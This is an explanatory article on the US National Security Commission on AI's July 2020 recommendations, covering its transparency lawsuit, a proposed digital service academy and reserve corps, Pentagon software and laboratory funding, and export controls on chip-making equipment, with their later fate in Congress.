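# The National Security Commission on AI's Second Quarter Recommendations of July 2020

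## The commission, its July 2020 memo and the route into law

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body of 15 members that advised the US government from 2019 to 2021. Congress created it in 2018 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. On 22 July 2020 the commission sent Congress and the executive branch a six-part memo, *Second Quarter Recommendations*. The memo's proposals ranged from a federal university for civilian technologists to controls on the machines that print computer chips.

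Congress asked the commission how the United States should develop AI to meet its security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the topics, which included competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. The commission could only make recommendations. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to Levine's *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

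Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, was vice chair. Four other members were serving executives of large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities, venture capital and government. They included Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, and José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University.

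The final report was due in March 2021, but the commissioners decided to publish the recommendations they were already confident about each quarter. They explained in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that AI was moving too fast to wait, and that the budget and defence bills of 2020 offered opportunities that would not last. At a Brookings Institution webinar a week after the July memo, Work described the first batch as "low hanging fruit" and the second as the start of "bigger ideas", according to the transcript, Brookings' *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020).

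### What the first memo had already asked for

The July memo leaves out civilian research funding and a national chip strategy because the commission had dealt with them in March.

The commission asked Congress to raise funding for non-defence AI research from the $973 million that the government had requested for fiscal 2020 to about $2 billion in fiscal 2021. It wanted the increase added to existing agency budgets and warned against relabelling existing work. The National Science Foundation would get $450 million, the Department of Energy $300 million, the National Institutes of Health $125 million, NASA $75 million and the standards institute NIST $50 million, with another $100 million for fellowships. These sums add up to $1.1 billion, a little over the "approximately $1 billion" that the commission named as the increase. The best evidence for the request was the National Science Foundation's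 record in 2018, when it funded $165 million of core AI research and left $185 million of highly rated proposals without money.

The commission also proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and government data for academics who could not afford their own. A task force would plan it within 180 days, and the first year of a five-year pilot would cost $25 million.

NSCAI found that the United States had no national microelectronics strategy and asked Congress to require one within 180 days, with a senior panel to oversee it. It wanted to raise annual spending on the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, the main chip research programme of the defence research agency DARPA, from about $250–300 million to $500 million. The strategy was to include an assessment of whether the United States and its allies should jointly restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment.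 By July, NSCAI was firmly recommending such restrictions.

### Secrecy, the court ruling and the public vote

For its first year, the commission worked in private. Levine reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group on privacy and civil liberties, counted more than a dozen meetings and over 100 briefings in the six months before September 2019. EPIC wrote to the commission asking for records and access to future meetings. The commission acknowledged the letter but did nothing further, and two weeks later EPIC sued.

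The suit rested mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to hand over existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, admit the public and publish their papers. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also exempts committees made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the government argued as a fallback that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees.

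McFadden rejected both arguments on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He found nothing in either law that stopped Congress from applying both to the same body. He also found that the exemption did not apply, because the commissioners' positions were neither permanent nor part-time. Congress had labelled the commission temporary, and the commissioners' work was intermittent, since they had other jobs and met in full session only every other month. McFadden held that the commission had to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

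The commission held its first public session by live stream on 20 July 2020. The commissioners unanimously approved the second-quarter recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The memo went to Congress two days later, which left outsiders who had watched the vote very little time to change the text.

The commission answered the charge of secrecy in the preface to its final report. It listed five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under the Freedom of Information Act and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It presented these as the result of a commitment to transparency but did not mention that the government had fought both disclosure duties in court. The two sides settled what remained of the records dispute in July 2021, according to Bloomberg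 Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

Critics also objected to who was giving the advice. EPIC pointed out that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the policies their executives were helping to write. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, raised conflict-of-interest questions about Schmidt, who was investing in American AI companies while he pressed the government to do more on AI. The commission's published response was that it had consulted widely with civil society, academics and officials, and that its members had reached consensus. That does not really meet the objection, since a body can consult widely and still favour what its members sell. The objection is strongest where the commission urged the Pentagon to buy more commercial AI software, and much weaker for proposals such as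 courses for ambassadors.

### The six tabs

There is a small puzzle about how many recommendations the commissioners approved. Work said 35, and so did Broadband Breakfast and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The table of contents of the published memo lists 34. The commission called the six parts "tabs" and wrote each to stand alone:

- Tab 1 has 11 recommendations on research inside the Department of Defense, including shared software, a data catalogue, test beds for AI systems and more flexible laboratory funding.
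- Tab 2 has six on getting AI into use, in military operations and in the Pentagon's offices.
- Tab 3 has three on the government's shortage of technologists: a part-time reserve corps, more scholarships in return for service, and a digital service academy.
- Tab 4 has eight on export controls and the screening of foreign investment, with most weight on chip-making equipment.
- Tab 5 has five on preparing the State Department for technological competition with China and Russia.
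- Tab 6 has one, that agencies adopt a set of practices, the Key Considerations, for developing and fielding AI responsibly.

### Tab 2: exercises, offices and a classified annex

In Tab 2, the commission complained that the government kept writing strategies that praised AI and then failed to carry them out. Its main remedy was a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's statement of its military priorities. For each operational problem in the strategy, the annex would set out what capability was needed, when the department would develop or buy it, what data and computing it required, and how it would reach the troops. The commission wanted the annex by January 2021, with a review every year. A steering committee, which the commission had proposed in March, would oversee the work, with two senior defence officials and one senior intelligence official as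 joint chairs.

The second group of proposals concerned experiments. Armies develop ways of fighting by testing ideas in war games and exercises and discarding those that fail, and NSCAI argued that AI had to go through the same process. It asked the secretary of defense to include AI in all major exercises. It also wanted an existing fund for battlefield experiments to either create a category for AI or favour proposals that used it. The exercises would teach commanders what the tools could do and produce data for improving them.

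The commission also recommended changes to office work. The Pentagon would automate routine tasks and build department-wide datasets in areas such as personnel, finance, logistics and health care, starting with those that supported its financial audit. Individual units would get matching funds to buy commercial AI tools that suited them. The commission warned that overlapping rules on collecting and sharing data would defeat the effort unless senior leaders removed them first.

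Nothing in Tab 2 needed a new law, so it was easy to adopt or ignore. Congress took up the steering committee only in part when it allowed the secretary of defense, in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, to set one up. It did not require the secretary to do so, and it gave the director of national intelligence no such power. The same act abolished the post of chief management officer, the official the commission had suggested might lead the office reforms. The January 2021 date for the annex passed, and the commission repeated the request in its final report that March. It is hard to judge from outside whether the department ever wrote such an annex, because the document would be secret.

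The Pentagon did later run AI experiments and adopt AI office tools, but with no visible link to the memo. US Northern Command began the Global Information Dominance Experiments in late 2020, using AI to combine sensor data for commanders, and the Pentagon's central AI office later took over the series. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial AI models to its whole workforce. This is close to the commission's wish for commercial tools across the organisation, though it came five years later and uses a kind of software that barely existed in 2020.

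### Tab 5: the State Department and its cyber bureau

China had overtaken the United States in number of diplomatic missions, 276 to 273, and was working to shape the technical standards of new technologies. Responsibility for such matters at the State Department was spread across many offices. The commission proposed a council of senior officials, the Strategic Innovation and Technology Council, to set direction. The commission also wanted technology officers in embassies and a renewed post in Silicon Valley, where the department had placed its first representative in 2016–17. Training for new diplomats, ambassadors and their deputies would cover AI, and the Foreign Service Institute would add a separate course on emerging technology. The commission recommended that Congress hold hearings on the department's progress.

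The most concrete item was a new Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technology. The State Department had proposed the bureau in June 2019, with 80 people, a budget of $20.8 million and a Senate-confirmed ambassador in charge. The plan stalled because the department and Congress disagreed about where to put the bureau. The department wanted it under the official in charge of arms control and international security. Supporters of a rival House bill wanted a broader office that would also handle the digital economy and freedom online. The commission backed the department's version and asked both sides to move ahead.

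Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved that version in January 2021, in the last weeks of the Trump administration, but the next administration did not keep it. His successor, Antony Blinken, opened a differently designed Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. It combined security, economic policy and digital freedom, and at first reported to the deputy secretary. Congress wrote the bureau into law that December. Nathaniel Fick, its first ambassador, set out to place a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy, which partly meets the commission's proposals on staffing and training. In January 2023 the department opened a separate envoy's office for critical and emerging technology, including AI.

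The commission got a bureau, but not the kind it had argued for. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the department, moved the bureau under the official responsible for economic affairs, and planned a new Bureau of Emerging Threats on the arms control side to handle the security work. The planned bureau broadly resembles the one the commission endorsed in 2020. The long delay came less from doubts about AI than from a dispute over whether technology diplomacy is mainly a security matter.

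### From recommendation to statute

The commission could only advise Congress, but it tried to make its ideas easy to pass. Appendix C of the memo contains draft bill text that a member of Congress could introduce with few changes. The text covers only four of the recommendations: laboratory funding, the reserve corps, the academy and the screening of foreign investments. Most of the others were requests to departments, which could act on their own authority. Appendix B is a draft executive order for the president to sign, and Appendix D is a funding table.

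Congress normally creates and funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation permits the programme to exist, sets its rules and may suggest a sum. An appropriation supplies the money, in a separate bill from separate committees. The commission's draft for the academy would have "authorized to be appropriated" $40 million for initial costs. Had Congress passed those words unchanged, they would have established the academy without funding it. The NDAA is an authorisation, so it could not by itself deliver the doubled research budget proposed in the March memo, even if its drafters supported the increase.

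Work called Congress the commission's "primary customers", and the NDAA was the obvious bill for its recommendations, since it passes every year and carries hundreds of unrelated provisions. The timing in 2020 was tight, as the memo arrived between the House's vote on its version on 21 July and the Senate's vote on its own on 23 July. Negotiators then had to merge the two bills, and at that stage a provision already in one of them has a much better chance of becoming law than a new one.

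Commissioners Schmidt, Clyburn and Griffiths testified that autumn before the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. Its chairman, Jim Langevin, and senior Republican, Elise Stefanik, had championed the commission. Congress published the hearing record. In October the commission submitted another 66 recommendations. Schmidt told reporters that the commission had deliberately tried that year to get its proposals into the NDAA, and some of its workforce measures were already in versions of the bill, according to Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI*.

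President Trump vetoed the finished bill on 23 December 2020. He wanted Congress to repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits, and he opposed renaming military bases that honoured Confederate officers. Neither objection concerned the commission. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the vote in each chamber. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on 28 December, the Senate followed by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021, and the bill became law.

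Several provisions of the act closely match the commission's first memo. Congress created a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource and required a national strategy for microelectronics research. It also raised the standing of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by placing it under the deputy secretary of defense, one level lower than the commission had asked for. In the preface to its final report, NSCAI said only that Congress had adopted "a number of our recommendations" in the act. It did not give a figure there or separate the March proposals from those of July or October, so the preface does not show how many of the July memo's recommendations were adopted.

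## A digital service academy and a reserve corps of technologists

Tab 3 covers the government's shortage of people who understand software and data. Washington already had two large schemes that paid for a technical degree in return for government work. CyberCorps, a National Science Foundation programme for cybersecurity students, produced an average of 275 graduates a year from 2015 to 2019. The Defense Department's SMART programme produced about 315 a year from 2016 to 2019, by the commission's count, and only about half of the students who won its awards in 2019 were in digital subjects. The SMART figure may be too high, because the commission seems to have counted new awards as graduates. The memo also says that 1,262 scholarships were awarded over those four years, which averages to the same 315 a year. Even if the figure is right, the two schemes together supplied fewer than 600 people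 a year.

The commission also argued that scholarships scattered new employees across the government without shared training or a sense of purpose. Military officers train together, and the ties they form help them change their services later. The military academies supply only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers, but their graduates hold a far larger share of senior posts. The Naval Academy alone had produced 29 chiefs of naval operations. Low numbers alone would justify only more scholarships. The case for a new university depends on the claim that shared training builds a common culture, and the commission offered little evidence for it beyond the comparison with the armed forces.

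### The academy, year by year

The United States Digital Service Academy would be an accredited federal university, independent of any department. Students would pay nothing for tuition, room or board. In their first year they would take a core curriculum that included history, government, mathematics and science, then spend the summer at a private company. In the second year they would choose a technical major, such as AI, cybersecurity or computational biology, apply for a security clearance and work in two government agencies.

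Anyone who attended class on the first day of the third year would owe the government five years of civilian work after graduation. Students would do another company internship that summer. In the final year, they would rank their preferred agencies and careers, and the academy would match them to posts. An interagency board would set a minimum and maximum number of graduates for each agency every year.

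Graduates would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale, and could rise to GS-11 during their five years of service. Under the draft bill, a graduate who left early would repay the cost of the degree, less 20 percent for each year served. Graduates could also delay their service to take a subsidised graduate degree if they agreed to serve two more years for every year of study.

The commission planned two years of preparation, a first class of 500 students at the start of year three, and a first graduation in year six or seven. It asked Congress for $40 million over the first two years, for administration only. It did not estimate the additional cost of a site and buildings, but expected private donors to help. The draft bill would let the academy accept gifts from companies and offer naming rights in return, but would bar gifts that might compromise the integrity of a government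 programme. These gift provisions give some support to EPIC's complaint about the commissioners' business interests.

The commission modeled the academy on the five military academies, but it would train only civil servants. Without military training or parade grounds, it would have a simpler curriculum and a smaller campus. Its courses would be more technical, and its graduates would work across the whole government. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, had proposed a digital academy in September 2019, but as a military service academy. The commission pointed out that the existing academies already produce hundreds of uniformed computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians each year. The idea of a civilian academy was older. At the Brookings webinar, Work recalled a bipartisan 2007 Senate bill to create a public service academy, which never became law.

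### A reserve corps for people with other jobs

The commission proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps for the many technologists who want to help the government without leaving their careers. Members would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, teachers or developers. Military reservists serve about as long, with two or three days a month and one 14-day stretch each year.

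The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, would choose full-time officials to lead teams, or "nodes". Each leader would recruit and screen the node's members and pick its projects. OMB would handle security clearances and paperwork, and the agencies that asked for help would pay for the members' time. As with military reservists, employers could not dismiss members or delay their promotion for serving. Members would be responsible for spotting their own conflicts of interest and stepping aside, which is a weak safeguard because a software company's engineer might advise an agency on software.

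The commission illustrated the corps with an invented example. A node leader, "Jennifer", recruits people who have worked with health-care data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needs a better database and wants its chronic disease centre to learn new ways of managing data. Jennifer sends four reservists to work on the database for 14 days and two to design and teach a course over ten days. One of the reservists, "Michael", studied computer science on a corps scholarship and works full time as an analyst at a health-care company. The job takes 76 working days in total, which equals the combined yearly minimum for two members. A corps of a few hundred people could do many small jobs like this one.

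As an incentive, each member could receive up to $50,000 for courses, conferences or student loans. The corps would also pay full tuition for students who agreed to serve in it for five years after graduation. Work had mainly these students in mind when he described the plan to reporters. He said they could join "the Googles, Amazons and Apples of the world" and come back for 38 days a year, Federal News Network reported.

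The commission asked for $16 million over two years. If every member received the full $50,000, that sum would cover 320 people and leave nothing for scholarships or staff, so the corps could only have started as a trial, and the draft bill described it as a pilot. The drafting was hasty in places. One clause required 30 days of service a year and another required 38, and the bill required six years from scholarship students, while the memo's main text required five.

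### More scholarships

The commission approved of the existing scholarship programs but wanted them to be larger and to focus more on AI. CyberCorps placed 92 to 95 percent of its graduates in government jobs. The commission wanted CyberCorps to award 85 more scholarships a year and SMART to award 100 more. It requested $6 million and $7 million for these increases, based on a cost of about $70,000 per student per year. Those sums pay for only one year of study. If each additional student needed two years of support, the annual cost would double once a second intake arrived.

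### Objections and replies

In Times Higher Education's *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government* (2020), Philip Altbach, who studies higher education at Boston College, called $40 million "insufficient" to set up a university. He would have given the money to community colleges, which already train people for the technology industry, and he saw a risk that the academy would become politicised. Schmidt said at Brookings that the academy would at least pay for itself once the cost of developing talent was counted. He gave no figures, and without a cost estimate for the campus, nobody could check his claim.

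Altbach's suggestion also raised the question of duplication. José-Marie Griffiths replied for the commission that many graduates of existing universities go into private industry, and that a guaranteed job would attract students who might otherwise choose Stanford or MIT. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, welcomed the academy as a competitor and a source of collaborators. On the overlap with scholarships, Mignon Clyburn said at an event in May 2021 that the government would lack enough AI talent even with "maximum use" of scholarships and special hiring powers (Turner, *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, 2021).

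That reply works against scholarships at their present size, but not against a much larger programme. At the commission's figure of $70,000 per student, a year of scholarships for 500 students at existing universities would cost $35 million, which is less than the academy would have spent on administration before it taught anyone.

Clyburn also said that the academy and the corps would "immediately" address the shortage. The corps might have done so within a year or two, but under the commission's own timetable, the academy would not produce its first graduates for at least six years.

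The hardest objection was that a new university would not change the government's pay or hiring rules. Griffiths accepted that companies move faster and often pay more. Schmidt thought the usual worry about pay was wrong, because in his experience many people wanted to serve but had found no programme that suited them. The academy would have reduced delays by starting security clearances early, but it would not have changed the salaries graduates earned in government. People may be willing to serve out of patriotism for five years but less willing to stay for twenty.

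### Congress chooses scholarships over a campus

At a House hearing in 2020, Clyburn urged Congress to create both the academy and the corps, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform*. The NDAA for fiscal 2021 created neither, and the commission recommended them again in its final report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, then became the academy's main sponsor. She proposed a version focused on cyber operations in May 2021 and requested a study from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, according to Nextgov's *What agency tech leaders think about a U.S. Digital Service Academy* (2021).

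For the study, *Digital Services* (2021), GAO held a half-day online discussion with 15 people, mostly technology and data officials from civilian agencies, and summarised their views. None of the 15 came from the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, the employers that had most concerned the commission. GAO did not estimate what an academy would cost, and it did not recommend for or against creating one.

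The participants agreed that agencies needed more people with digital skills, and one said that a single agency had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring them. They thought an academy could help, but they envisioned a different one from the commission's. Several preferred master's graduates to undergraduates because agencies needed people who could lead projects. The participants left the academy's size undecided until agencies could estimate how many graduates they could take on.

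The participants' main doubts were about what would happen after graduation. Agencies at their staffing limits could not hire academy graduates even if they had the money. By one participant's account, bringing in a new employee took nine months on average, and 19 months for one recent digital leader. Another participant's agency had hired AI specialists before it had the systems or projects for them, and most had left. Two participants put the lowest starting grade for digital staff at GS-9, above the GS-7 that the commission had planned for academy graduates. A half-day discussion is thin evidence, but the participants would have had to hire the graduates, and the obstacles they described would have made it hard to hire recruits from any source.

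In the NDAA for fiscal 2022, Congress told the Defense Department to report by January 2023 on whether to establish a National Cyber Academy. *NDAA Final Language Includes Roadmap To Establish Gillibrand's Seminal Cyber Academy* (2021), from Gillibrand's office, describes a plan very close to the commission's. Students would earn a free degree, complete internships and then work as civilians across the government. A yearly assessment of agencies' needs would guide where they were placed.

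A year later Gillibrand backed a much smaller programme, the "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" created by the NDAA for fiscal 2023. It has no campus and pays for students to attend existing universities. A House source told Nextgov that the idea came from the commission but "has been modified substantially" (*Gillibrand subs military-services style cyber academy idea for DOD scholarship program*, 2022). Gillibrand's spokesperson called the programme a "bridge" to a physical academy, which remained the long-term goal. IEEE-USA, an association of American engineers, also traced the programme to the commission and warned that the department would probably move slowly until Congress appropriated money.

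The programme is now called the Department of Defense Cyber Service Academy. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Cyber Scholarship Program* chapter set out its terms. A scholarship covers tuition, fees, books and living costs for up to five years, and the student owes one year of work for each year of support. Eligible subjects include AI and machine learning. As amended in December 2023, the law requires at least 1,000 awards a year from fiscal 2026, unless the secretary of defense tells Congress that the department needs fewer.

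On paper, that is more than five times the 185 extra scholarships the commission had requested and twice the size of the academy's first class. But the recipients work almost entirely for the Defense Department. Normally, no more than 10 percent of a graduating class can go to intelligence agencies outside the department, and other civilian agencies receive none. Congress adopted the commission's argument about numbers but not its argument about culture, since the students do not train together.

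CyberCorps also grew. It had placed about 3,600 graduates in government by mid-2020, according to the memo, and more than 4,500 by December 2022, according to Nextgov. That suggests roughly 360 placements a year, up from 275, which is close to the increase the commission wanted. Both totals are round and may have been out of date when published, so the growth rate is approximate.

### The reserve corps stalls in the House

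The reserve corps did not get as far as the academy. U.S. Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican from Texas, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced *H. R. 4818* (2021) on 29 July 2021. Their bill changed the name from National Reserve Digital Corps to National Digital Reserve Corps and moved the corps from OMB to the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, according to ProPublica's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021).

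The Washington Times (2021) reported in September that the sponsors had also offered the corps as an amendment to the defence bill, the NDAA for fiscal 2022, with more than 30 co-sponsors from both parties. Gonzales later told Federal News Network that the House had passed the amendment. If so, the corps must have been dropped in negotiations with the Senate, because the two members introduced a new *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) in January 2023.

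The new version would have required less service than the commission's plan. Reservists would sign up for three years and work 30 days a year, according to *Representatives Robin Kelly, Tony Gonzales Introduce Bill* (2023), from Representative Kelly's office. The sponsors introduced the corps again in June 2023. The House sent that bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2023) shows no further progress. The corps had supporters in both parties and would have cost little, and no published objection explains why it failed.

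### Hiring people who already have the skills

While Congress debated how to train technologists, successive administrations recruited them directly. In August 2021 the Biden administration launched the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers. By the time its first fellows finished, it had recruited more than 80 people for 19 agencies, according to GSA. A separate "AI Talent Surge" hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The Digital Corps continued under the next administration and in July 2026 graduated its largest class so far (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026).

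The Trump administration started a larger program, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It brings engineers into agencies for two years, mostly at grades GS-13 and GS-14, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted 1,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Federal News Network noted in *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) that the announcement followed a year in which the government lost more than 300,000 employees. OPM's company partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four firms whose executives had sat on the commission.

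Tech Force missed its target date by a wide margin. It had hired about 200 people by late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), but few had started work. By mid-November about 500 were on the job, half the goal, as FedScoop reported in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Despite much higher pay, the program still faced procedural obstacles that would have been familiar to GAO's participants. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of slow onboarding, and a GSA official blamed the rules that give veterans priority in hiring. The government then put that official on leave for a time.

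Even so, direct hiring has been faster than an academy could have been. If Congress had approved the academy in the NDAA for fiscal 2021 and kept to the memo's timetable, the first class would have entered in 2023 and graduated in 2027. In its first year, Tech Force placed as many engineers as that entire class would have supplied. But its members owe two years of service, while the academy's graduates would have owed five.

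The administration has continued to build on the model. In June 2026 the Pentagon opened its own branch, War Force (Graham, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026). It is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data, according to Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026). In August OPM set a goal that at least 33 percent of all outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026). In November a House member introduced a bill to help keep technology fellows in government by giving them a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026).

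## Defence research funding and control of chip-making equipment

Scientists at the Defense Department's 63 laboratories often could not install free software that university researchers used every day. Before software can run on a military network, a security official must grant an authorisation to operate, which certifies that the remaining risk is acceptable. Clearing outside software sometimes took more than a year. The department also approved software separately for each network, so one laboratory could wait months for a tool that another was already using.

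Tab 1 proposed a central repository of AI software. The department would test each piece of software once and label it for the networks it could run on. The Air Force already ran something similar, called Platform One. The commission also wanted officials to accept one another's security approvals by default. Department policy encouraged this but let officials refuse without justification. The commission wanted them to have to show why the other agency's approval was not good enough. For software that changes constantly, officials would approve a team's process of building and testing instead of each release. Automatic checks would run on every new version, and the team would lose its approval if the software exceeded set limits.

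A department-wide data catalogue would show researchers what data existed, who held it and how to request it. The main obstacle the commission saw was that the people in charge of data earned credit for restricting access to it. The commission suggested requiring researchers to register their data in the catalogue to keep their funding.

The department later adopted versions of both ideas. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered its branches to list their data in a common catalogue. In May 2024 she told them to accept each other's security approvals unless the risk was too great. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had already called for shared approvals in 2019, so the commission at most added pressure.

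The commission also wanted AI specialists, purchasing officials and eventual users to work on the same team from the start. It pointed to teams of three to six people who were building AI tools alongside troops in the field. It asked the other military services to copy the Army Research Laboratory's Open Campus, where government and visiting scientists had worked side by side since 2013. Tab 1 also proposed a common framework for testing AI.

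### One budget line for software

Congress gives the Pentagon money in categories that must be kept separate. Research money pays for development, procurement money buys the finished product, and operations money keeps it running. This suits a ship, which the Navy designs, buys and then maintains. Software has no such stages, because the people who repair it are usually also adding to it. A manager has to decide which category each piece of work belongs to, which is even harder for an AI system that needs constant retraining.

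The Pentagon wanted to test a single budget line, Budget Activity 8, that would pay for all of this work. Officials spoke of nine pilot programmes, but Acquisition Talk's *Here are the pilot programs for the new Software Budget Appropriation* (2020) found only eight in the budget request, and the commission also listed eight. Inside Defense's *DOD proposes new pilot programs fund software through single budget activity* put the request at $696 million. The commission asked Congress to fund the pilot in fiscal 2021. It wanted the department to add an early-stage AI research project for fiscal 2022, because all the chosen programmes were well past that stage.

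Congress funded the pilot, but the Pentagon had requested the money five months before the memo. Eight programmes received $664 million in fiscal 2021 and about $714 million in fiscal 2022, according to Nextgov's *Funding for DOD's software pilots holds strong in 2022* (2022). The NDAA for fiscal 2022 had authorised 12 programmes, but appropriators funded only eight. More than a third of the money went to the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare teams, known as Project Maven, which use AI to analyse images. Maven was already running, and none of the listed programmes looks like the early research project the commission had wanted.

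The fiscal 2026 budget request still called the software budget category a pilot, although it sought $402.8 million for one new data programme alone, as HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities* shows. The House Armed Services Committee's draft text for the fiscal 2027 NDAA has a section on reforming software budgets, so Congress was still dealing with the problem six years later.

### The laboratory directors' fund

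Section 219 of the NDAA for fiscal 2009 lets laboratory directors set aside money for projects of their own choosing. Part of the money comes from a surcharge on customers. If an Army programme office orders $10,000 of laboratory work, a 4 percent surcharge brings the bill to $10,400, and the director can spend the extra $400 on research, training or buildings. The fund matters most for buildings and equipment, which rarely get priority over barracks and runways in the main construction budget. It paid for 39 percent of laboratory infrastructure investment between fiscal 2013 and 2015.

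Many laboratories were not using the full 4 percent allowance. Navy laboratories charged customers 2 percent and Army laboratories charged 2 to 3 percent, while Air Force laboratories charged nothing and drew on their own budgets instead. The commission suggested that Congress could make 4 percent compulsory, which would also stop laboratories from undercutting each other. Its draft bill only urged directors to get as close to 4 percent as they could.

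The law also capped each building project at $6 million. The commission's draft would have doubled the limit for AI facilities, but Congress left it unchanged in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Unspecified minor construction* (2021) shows. In 2022 Congress made the authority permanent and opened a separate route for larger laboratory projects, worth up to $150 million a year in total. In December 2023 it raised the limit to $9 million for laboratories of every kind, according to the later text on GovInfo, the government's online library of laws. This was half the increase the commission had proposed for AI facilities. The cap was still $9 million in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Unspecified Minor Construction*.

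### Which parts of AI a government can control

Tab 4 dealt with keeping technology away from competitors, above all China. The commission was wary of export controls and proposed a three-part test for new ones:

- A control should be narrow and clear, and should hit a choke point where it hurts a competitor's military capabilities much more than American companies.
- It should have a definite strategic aim and allow for how long the competitor would need, and how much it would cost, to build a substitute.
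- Allies that make the same technology should join in. Otherwise the competitor buys from them and only American companies lose.

The memo cites Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, as a warning for the second part. After the United States cut it off from Google's Android software in May 2019, Huawei sped up work on its own operating system and then said it would not return to Android even if the United States restored its access.

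The commission ranked the ingredients of AI by how well they met its test for export controls. Hardware came first because few companies make the most advanced equipment. Data came second, as a possible later target. This included bulk genetic and personal records, as well as the weights of trained models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Algorithms came last because researchers publish many of them freely and change them constantly, and most have civilian uses. A broad ban on exporting AI software would probably push American companies to do their research abroad.

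The government also lacked people who could write good rules. The Commerce Department had an advisory committee of about 20 outside technical experts, but the committee took nearly two years to hold its first meeting under its new name, in May 2020. A 2018 law required the department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, but the department had not named any. The commission drafted an executive order that would have set a 120-day deadline, required officials to consult the experts, and created a network of research centres to advise on controls. It also proposed AI systems to sort licence applications by risk. No president signed the order. In 2022 Commerce stopped trying to separate "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and continued to control items case by case.

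### Why the machines and not the chips

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. ArF immersion machines shine an ultraviolet laser through a thin layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns in a single pass. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. These labels no longer match any physical measurement.

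The commission gave four reasons for choosing to control chip-making equipment. First, AI needed ever more computing power. OpenAI estimated that the amount used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Second, China depended on imported chips. It bought more than $200 billion of them in 2016, and its best manufacturer, SMIC, could produce only small quantities at 14 nanometres. Third, the machines were extremely hard to copy or steal. An EUV machine cost $120 million, weighed 180 tons and filled three Boeing 747s. Fourth, allies controlled the supply. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines and had 88 percent of the market for ArF immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan had the rest of that market.

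Chips themselves were a worse target for export controls than chip-making equipment, because several countries made general-purpose chips and a ban by the United States alone would mostly hurt American sellers. The commission did not rule out later controls on specialised AI chips, but it also saw an advantage in selling chips to China. If China could not make advanced chips, it would have to keep buying them from the United States and its allies, which would give Washington leverage.

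The commission recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep both EUV and ArF immersion machines out of China. The aim was to stay two generations ahead in chip manufacturing. To reduce the loss to ASML and Nikon, the US government would subsidise American companies that bought such machines, through a tax credit in the proposed CHIPS for America Act.

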